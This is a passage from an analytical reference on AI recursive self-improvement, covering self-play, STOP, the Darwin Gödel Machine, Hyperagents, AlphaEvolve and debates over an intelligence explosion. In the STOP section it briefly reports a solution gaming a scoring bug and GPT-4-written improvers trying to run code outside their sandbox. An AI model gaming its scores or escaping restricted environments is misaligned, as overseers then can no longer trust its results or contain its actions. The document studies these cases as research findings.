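| *SPIRAL* | Word-based games | Rules of the game | 8.6% in mathematics |
| *R-Zero* | Mathematics questions it writes itself | Its own most common answer | 7.5 points in general reasoning |
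| *SPICE* | Questions written from documents | Answers taken from the documents | 9.8% in general reasoning |
| *Self-play SWE-RL* | Faults it inserts into software | Software tests | 10.4 points at fixing problems described in words |

The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In the last case, the task was also closely related to the training. But in every case, a model improved at a task it had not directly practised, which AlphaZero never did.

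### Where the gains stop

*R-Zero* reports that over three rounds, the questions became harder and the share of answers treated as correct that really were correct fell from 79% to 63%. Scores on outside tests were still rising, but the model was learning from more and more mistakes. Eurisko had a similar weakness when its rules could raise their own scores.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), from some of the same researchers, reports that systems without guidance often level off quickly or get worse. Their questions can drift away from anything useful or become too similar. The researchers used a small number of human examples to guide the model that sets the questions. An eight-billion-parameter model then scored three points higher in mathematics than it had with *R-Zero*.

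Running a program is a reliable way to check answers about its output, but a model could still spend all its time on puzzles that teach it nothing new. Chess supplied AlphaZero with difficult positions for as long as its opponent improved. A language model that writes its own tasks can practise only the tasks it can generate, unless documents or real software provide others.

### New ability or better use of old ability

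AlphaZero started with random weights, so all its skill must have come from training. A language model, however, may already be able to solve a problem but rarely do so, in which case training may only make the right answer more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

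1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues compared base models from several families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that current training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach. Self-play on language models uses much the same learning rules, so the result probably applies to it too, though its tasks come from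 a different source, which could matter.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It reports that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. They did little for models from other families. Many of the best-known self-play results also come from Qwen models, and *Absolute Zero* reports a much smaller gain, about three points, for a Llama model from Meta.

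*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, found evidence that training can give a model new abilities. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles, and it learned to solve some that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The model improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. In areas such as mathematics, where the base model was already strong, longer training did less to widen the range of problems the model could solve.

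The two findings are compatible if training first brings out what a model already knows and adds new ability only with long practice on unfamiliar tasks. However, people chose the problems for *ProRL*. A model that sets its own tasks has to find the subjects where it is weakest, and it is least able to write good questions about those subjects.

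## Do language-model systems that rewrite their own code break out of the narrow pattern?

Chalmers gave programming as one example of a capacity that might amplify itself, but for a long time no program could write code well enough to test the idea. Eurisko caused bugs when it edited its own control code, and AlphaZero couldn't edit its code at all. Language models can write working programs, including the programs that run them, so researchers can test both of Chalmers's premises, that better programming leads to still better programmers and that other abilities rise along with it.

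Most of the experiments change an agent's scaffold, which is cheap to edit and test, and leave its base model alone.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, who was then at Stanford University, and his co-authors built an early system of this kind. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with a short program called an improver. It receives a solution s to some task, a function u that scores solutions, and access to a language model L. It returns a new solution:

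s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first improver, which people wrote, asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is a program too, it can serve as the solution that needs improving. All it needs is a score, û, which is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

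I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (û, I(t−1), L)

This meets Haase's closure condition, because each round produces the program that runs the next one.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds, though a single run could get worse from one round to the next. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%.

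GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, but it failed because its changes often damaged the improver. In Chalmers's terms, GPT-3.5 seems to have been below the takeoff point and GPT-4 above it, at least for a few rounds.

GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several good solutions at once, or tried bold changes early and cautious ones later. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers from the bit-string puzzle on five new tasks.

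| New task | Score before any improvement | With the original improver | With the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String distance puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Bit-string puzzle with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

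The improvement carried over to all five tasks, although the gain on one was less than two points. All five are small algorithmic problems that a computer can score quickly, so the transfer was broad only within programming puzzles.

STOP also had a problem like Eurisko's H59, the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. One solution returned predictions in an unexpected format, so the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvers, about 0.4% of those from GPT-4 tried to run code outside the restricted environment, usually with a comment about efficiency.

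### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language-model agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

Their system, the DGM, starts with one agent, which has a frozen base model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It keeps every working agent in an archive and repeats the same steps:

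1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. It examines the parent's test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

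A run consisted of 80 rounds. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python software. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, roughly matching the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and made heavy use of paid commercial models.

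The changes were mostly practical. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Keeping weaker agents helped too, because the best agent's line of descent included two changes that had temporarily lowered the score.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. This is the fixed-improver control described at the start of this reference, which the 2021 experiment with learned optimizers lacked. The fixed version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off and the full system overtook it. Better agents therefore helped make better agents, and the self-improvement loop closed to that extent.

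The comparison doesn't show that the gains were proportionate. The benchmark measures how many programming tasks an agent can solve, and Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which solves more of them is also better at modifying itself. They didn't separately measure how good the new versions each agent produced were likely to be. They also leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

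### What carries over when the model is frozen

A scaffold might suit only the model it evolved with, so Zhang and colleagues tested the best one with other models. Replacing the original scaffold with the evolved one raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The gain in percentage points was about four times as large with Claude.

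The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also shows how much the frozen model matters. During evolution, the DGM used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reached 50.0%. Swapping in the newer model added 9.5 points, a gain that came from Anthropic's training rather than from the DGM. But the same swap added nothing with the original scaffold, so the benefit of improving either the model or the scaffold depended on the other.

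The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on tasks in all of them. These results are good evidence that the agents had not merely learned the quirks of one benchmark, but all the tests were programming tests.

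*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, instead of between rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents with a measure based on the clade, an agent together with all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre benchmark score may still be the best parent. This measure is closer to Chalmers's G′ than a benchmark score is, because it rewards an agent for what it can create.

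### Hyperagents and the editable improver

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change next, and the agents couldn't alter it. The procedure was also designed for programming tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents* (2026). A *hyperagent* is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the task agent and itself.

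They tested the new system on programming, on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing a reward function, the scoring rule that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The robot practised walking forward, and in the final test the system had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
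|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The scores are medians of five runs. The original DGM, which had more than doubled its programming score, typically made no progress on either job until people rewrote its procedure. Hyperagents rewrote their own procedure and slightly outscored the hand-adapted DGM, though the difference was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, they reached 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the DGM.

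The starting agent's score of 0.0 on paper review exaggerates the later improvement. Its answers were in the wrong format, and even random guesses in the right format would have scored above zero. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning to format answers correctly.

A further experiment directly measured the ability to improve other agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score on this unfamiliar task rose by 0.630, while the original meta agent typically achieved no improvement. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so almost all of what carried over was skill at making improvements.

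The evolved meta agents had written a tool for tracking scores and a memory for storing notes on what had worked. In one note, a meta agent recorded that the latest version was accepting 94% of papers, judged this an overcorrection and listed stricter criteria for the next attempt. Tracking scores and keeping notes are useful for improving almost any program, which would explain why these habits transferred.

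The advantage shrank in longer runs. When the meta agents were free to keep changing, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 after 200 rounds and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains were also smaller when hyperagents started from an existing expert-designed grader, whose accuracy on the full benchmark they raised from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The base model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed.

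### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is less able to revise itself than a hyperagent, but its results have reached the base model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores them, and the models then build on the best correct versions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has been used for tasks including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and improving kernels, the small routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

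One of those kernels was used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a complete loop through the base model. The company measured the saving, but nobody outside it has checked the figure.

The saving was small because the kernel accounted for little of the training time. If it ran 23% faster, its own running time fell by about 19%, so a 1% saving overall means the kernel took up roughly 5% of the total. Eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only that 5%. If each generation of the model cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations, and a model that trains faster is not necessarily a better programmer.

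People also provided much of the guidance in AlphaEvolve's other projects. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used it for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

### Automated research inside Anthropic

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, which can create a wider self-improvement loop. Most of the evidence for how far this has gone comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures, which *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls patchy.

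In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

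The rise is striking, but Anthropic's own product produced the ratings. The index also measures the share of work that Claude leads, which is a poor guide to how fast the models improve. A company could automate a quarter of its tasks and still wait as long for the results of its experiments. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

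METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment on 5 November after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

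METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. It is close enough to a doubling that it may be consistent with the system card, particularly if the speed-up was recent. But few people can check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" to protect commercial information and avoid helping others go faster. He added that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

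METR also reported that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure deserves less weight, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, as METR (2026) warned in an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. Individual productivity can also rise much faster than a company's progress if another step slows the work. The Decoder reports that human code review had become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

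### How strong the feedback would have to be

A faster pace doesn't establish that the loop could sustain itself, because the companies were also hiring researchers and buying chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would still speed up if those inputs stopped growing. If it would, they call the process a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

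Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each one is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Their product is the elasticity for one full pass through the loop. Growth slows if the product is below 1, because each gain leads to a smaller one, and speeds up if it is above 1.

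For the first quantity, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To complete the loop, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

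The best available estimate is that each point of model improvement raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero. Growth of 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, a seven-point improvement would raise research effort by about 85%, far short of tripling it.

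Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the effect has probably been growing, so an average since early 2025 could understate its present strength. The twelvefold gain claimed in newer self-reports would put the figure just above the threshold, at about 17% a point over the same 16 points. However, the internal models behind that claim are probably more than 16 points ahead, which would lower the figure. Researchers' productivity is also only one part of research effort, because experiments need computing time too.

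Cunningham and colleagues also give two reasons why a loop might accelerate for a while and then stall. One is that improvements can reach a ceiling. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. The other is that AI may speed up one part of training but not another. If two necessary steps take an hour each, making the first ten times faster reduces the total from 120 minutes to 66, and a further tenfold speed-up saves only about five minutes more. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is a small example of this second limit.

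### Programming well and doing research

An agent that rewrites its scaffold needs to be good at programming. Improving the base model also requires choosing which questions to study and recognising when an approach has failed. If an agent gets better at programming but not at these other tasks, it won't necessarily get better at building its successor.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

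The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions.

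A second system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. But the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

The result contrasts with the record on tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results on the CORE-Bench benchmark to nearly all of them in fifteen months. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. Agents had become very good at research when someone had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

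This gap affects Chalmers's first premise as well as his second. If G is programming ability, the DGM shows some amplification while the base model stays frozen. The loop could continue past that model's limits only if it also included research judgement, which had not improved as fast as programming ability.

### Does training in code or mathematics help elsewhere?

Chalmers's second premise is about abilities outside the self-improvement loop. The scaffold experiments provide little evidence about those abilities, because making a scaffold better at fixing software doesn't change the model's knowledge of medicine or history. Studies that train the model itself are more informative. For example, self-play on programming puzzles improved some models' scores in mathematics.

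In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved in mathematics did not improve correspondingly in other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks.

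Training on the same mathematics can therefore improve or harm a model's other abilities, depending on how the model learns it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it may disturb existing skills less than imitation does. It may also strengthen general habits the model already had, such as checking an answer.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They trained models in six areas and tested how far training in each helped with the others. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks directly. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from,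 so training in other areas may have drawn out knowledge the models already had.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) tested an earlier stage by training models from scratch with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, while performance on code rose twelvefold. The researchers controlled the training data, so the code probably caused the gains outside programming, but those gains were far smaller than the gain in programming.

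Even weak transfer would be enough for Chalmers's second premise if it continued indefinitely. Each of these studies covers a limited amount of training, so we can't determine from them whether it would.

### Why scores rise together

Comparisons between models seem to support a much more favourable answer. Models that are good at programming are usually good at mathematics, science and general knowledge too. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the benchmark scores of about 100 models and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The most important was a general ability that raised scores on all the benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern to give each model a single score.

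Developers usually make a new model by training a larger network for longer, on more text about every subject, and then giving it extra practice in many of them. Scores in programming and history would therefore rise together even if neither skill affected the other, so the shared rise doesn't show that better programming raises the other scores.

Suppose three models from one company score 30%, 50% and 70% on programming and 40%, 55% and 70% on history. The correlation is perfect, and each 20-point gain in programming comes with a 15-point gain in history. Now suppose someone uses the DGM to raise the first model's programming score from 30% to 50%. The base model is frozen, so it contains no more information about history than before. Better tools might help it look things up, but there is no reason to expect its history score to rise to 55%, as the correlation would predict.

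Researchers must change a model's programming ability alone and measure its other abilities to find out whether programming raises them, as the training studies try to do. Even those studies start with models that have already been trained on text about nearly everything. The correlation is useful for predicting how the next general-purpose model will perform, as long as developers keep training models in the same way. A loop that concentrated on programming would depart from that training, so the correlation might not hold.

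Cunningham and colleagues' model separates the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to further algorithmic improvement, so they can accelerate while the broad ones lag. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raised broad capabilities by half as much as the previous doubling, efficiency could grow without limit while broad capabilities levelled off.

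They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. They also suggest it could spread if a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would let an AI quickly pick up work for which little data exists.

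## What do these cases show about self-amplification in general?

The record from Eurisko to the coding agents of 2026 suggests a short argument against Good's prediction:

1. These systems improved themselves.
2. None of them became generally capable as a result.
3. So self-amplification can stay within one capacity.

The problem with the argument is that a word changes between its first and third lines. A program can keep improving itself for a long time without its creative ability growing in proportion, as self-amplification requires, so the argument depends on how far each system got before it stopped.

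### What stopped each system

| System | What stopped or limited it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | New rules made the search less wasteful but no more inventive, and edits to the control code caused bugs | No sustained amplification |
| VeLO as its own trainer | It produced weaker or unstable optimizers | No amplification |
| STOP with GPT-3.5 | Its changes damaged the improver | No amplification |
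| Architecture search, including ASI-Arch | The designs never became part of the search | No closed loop |
| DiscoRL and ELO | People designed the process that did the improving | No closed loop |
| AlphaZero | Each network could play only one game | Amplification without correlation, if a fixed improver counts |
| The optimizers that trained one another in 2021 | The run ended after ten days | Possible amplification, no evidence of correlation |
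| Darwin Gödel Machine | The base model stayed frozen and the run ended after 80 rounds | Some amplification, with transfer within programming |
| Hyperagents | The base model stayed frozen | Some amplification, with transfer to a new subject |

A case supports the conclusion directly only if one capacity amplifies itself and other capacities don't rise with it. If a system's improvements never fed back into its ability to improve, its gains had no chance to compound, so its narrowness isn't evidence about self-amplification. If they did feed back but the gains died away, the obstacle was structural. Eurisko is therefore evidence about Chalmers's first premise, that some capacity amplifies itself, but not about his second, that other capacities rise with it.

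The second premise is hard to refute even with a long record, because if H has stayed flat so far, G may not have risen enough. A counterexample therefore needs a reason why no level of G would be enough to raise H.

AlphaZero's chess network could not take in a Go board, however good it became at chess, because its designers had built that limit into it. AlphaZero shows that a capacity can grow very large within such a limit, but it doesn't show what happens in a system without one.

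### Were the systems below the threshold?

A defender of Good's argument can reply that these systems were too weak to sustain a loop of self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the idea of a threshold with a nuclear pile, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. His central question is how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much ability a system gains by applying its ability to improving itself.

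In a pile, the corresponding number is k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. When k is below 1, the chain that starts with one neutron dies out after producing, on average:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, a few inches at a time. After each earlier pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened. After the last one, each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), but the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down.

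Someone who had watched only the earlier pulls might have concluded that piles always level off. The plateaus of Eurisko and VeLO could mislead us in the same way. Fermi wasn't misled, because he understood the physics and had calculated which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms.

The threshold objection is sound, but it can be used to excuse any failure unless someone measures how close a system is to the threshold. There are a few such measurements. Starting from the same program, STOP got worse over successive rounds with GPT-3.5 and better with GPT-4. The Darwin Gödel Machine eventually outperformed a version whose improver stayed fixed. For AI research as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues' product of three elasticities plays much the same role as k, and their main estimate was below 1. The first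 two results suggest that stronger models bring a loop closer to sustaining itself, which is evidence against treating Eurisko's plateau as typical.

Yudkowsky describes a future for each range of k. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gains log(1,000), or 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to the original 1,000 and starts again, it gains 6.915 units, and a third round raises the gain by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. With k slightly above 1, AI adds to steady economic growth and no single system pulls far ahead. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.

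He expects k to be well above 1. He argues that human evolution didn't need exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in intelligence. He also argues that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could reinvest them in its own hardware and algorithms. He admits that he heavily simplifies the evolutionary evidence. The systems in the table don't provide much support for his expectation, because none of them improved much through reinvestment.

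### Does a fixed improver count?

AlphaZero is the clearest case of narrow growth, but it may not be a case of self-amplification at all. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, shows why. At the start of its 40-day run, the system consisted of a network with random weights, a search, a learning algorithm and chips. It could already create the final network, since it went on to do so. Halfway through the run, the network was far stronger, but the system had the same equipment and was heading for the same result. The best player it could create had hardly changed despite the enormous rise in playing strength, so strict tracking fails.

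We could instead count only what the system can create in one day. A stronger network then produces a stronger successor, but the daily gains shrink as the learning curve flattens, so they still aren't proportionate. If a network only supplies games for a separate algorithm to learn from, Chalmers may also consider it too indirect a creator, as he did biological evolution.

However, a fixed part alone doesn't disqualify a system from self-amplification. In Chalmers's argument, the first creators are people, who can't redesign their own brains. The argument depends on whether the system they create is better than they are at creating the next one.

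A fixed improver can also produce general results. Natural selection works by mutation, recombination and survival, without foresight, yet it produced human intelligence. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, and notes that the number of trials could be much higher if most planets with life never produce intelligence. Natural selection also couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan later mutations, while an AI system can use each improvement immediately.

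Reusing an improvement immediately isn't enough for self-amplification either. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can process its own code. The result is a faster compiler that makes the same changes as before, so running it on itself again gains almost nothing. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of a loop that can't produce runaway improvement. Eurisko's rules against tampering with AND similarly saved time without leading to better ideas.

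If AlphaZero doesn't count, the direct evidence for the conclusion is much weaker than the long list of narrow systems suggests. It comes mainly from the 2021 optimizers and the coding agents. The optimizer experiment had no control in which the trainers stayed fixed, and the agents' improvements carried over to some tasks they hadn't practised.

### Chalmers needs only one type of system

Chalmers claims only that a self-amplifying capacity raises other capacities in at least one type of system, perhaps a particular set of architectures. Even a perfect example of narrow self-amplification, such as a chess program that improves only at chess, wouldn't contradict this.

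He also doesn't require the growth to continue forever. If the level of H that people care about requires a thousandfold rise in G, and each generation improves G by 10%, 73 generations are enough. That is still far more than any of these systems is known to have sustained at a constant rate.

Chalmers also allows for two capacities that amplify each other *jointly*, so that high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. Suppose that building a better language model takes both programming skill and research judgement, as Kirgis and colleagues' experiments suggest. A loop that raised only programming skill would eventually stall, so sustained self-amplification would have to raise research judgement too and couldn't stay confined to programming. It might still spread no further than the skills that AI research requires, which need not include medicine or diplomacy.

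A claim that *some* type of system will work is hard to refute with counterexamples, so it needs positive support. Chalmers's support comes mainly from people, who he thinks can build better programmers than themselves. The coding agents are the first programs to provide any support, though only over a short range.

### Who builds the offshoots?

Chalmers also needs only that G tracks H′, the capacity to create systems with H. His example is happiness. A system that is good at design may be no happier than others, but it could more plausibly create happy systems. These could appear as offshoots, outside the main line of increasingly capable designers.

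DeepMind's researchers, not AlphaZero, built the programs that followed it, and they reused its method but not its trained networks. We could treat the researchers and their programs as one system and say that its H′ rose, but then the capacity that spread was the researchers' skill at designing learning systems, and playing strength had little to do with its spread.

H′ is a more serious possibility for coding agents, because a program that writes software can write it for any purpose. The hyperagents experiment measured something close to H′ when agents that had evolved on other tasks built graders for olympiad mathematics. Their advantage shrank in longer runs, and the frozen base model supplied the knowledge of mathematics. But the agents built the new graders themselves, so this is the best evidence among these cases that self-improvement in one area can raise H′ in another.

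### Thorstad on growth

The objections so far answer the argument against Good's conclusion, but they give no reason to believe the conclusion. Thorstad argues that its defenders haven't given one either. He is addressing a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He says such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

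A period of rapid growth doesn't show that the growth will continue. A model of world population published in 1960 fitted the trend of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth later slowed, and the projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects growth in AI to slow partly because good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending led to more than 40 new approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell 18-fold, so the industry had to spend far more to maintain that pace. AI systems doing research might be cleverer or faster than people, but Thorstad argues that they would face the same shortage of ideas because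 it comes from the problems themselves.

Physical limits could slow progress further, and so could bottlenecks like the one that kept AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini's training small.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance, citing chess and Go ratings among his evidence. Those two examples depend on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. His examples from weather prediction and protein folding do not have this problem.

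He makes two objections to Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. The comparison draws on a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The first objection applies equally to sceptics who rely on a single plateau. For example, VeLO's failure to train a copy of itself is one observation about one design in 2022.

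Thorstad accepts that returns may be constant or even increasing in the early stages of research. Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration if AI increases the amount of research fast enough to compensate, and he notes that some models of explosive growth already include them. His case is therefore strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. It makes a long explosion less likely in both narrow and general capacities, but it gives no reason to think that a capacity that did explode would outpace the others.

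### Chalmers's reply to his critics

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds of diminishing returns. He said that a series of improvements can approach a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument excludes this by definition, because it requires every step to be at least a fixed size. The dispute is therefore about whether AI systems could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods as the old ones ran out.

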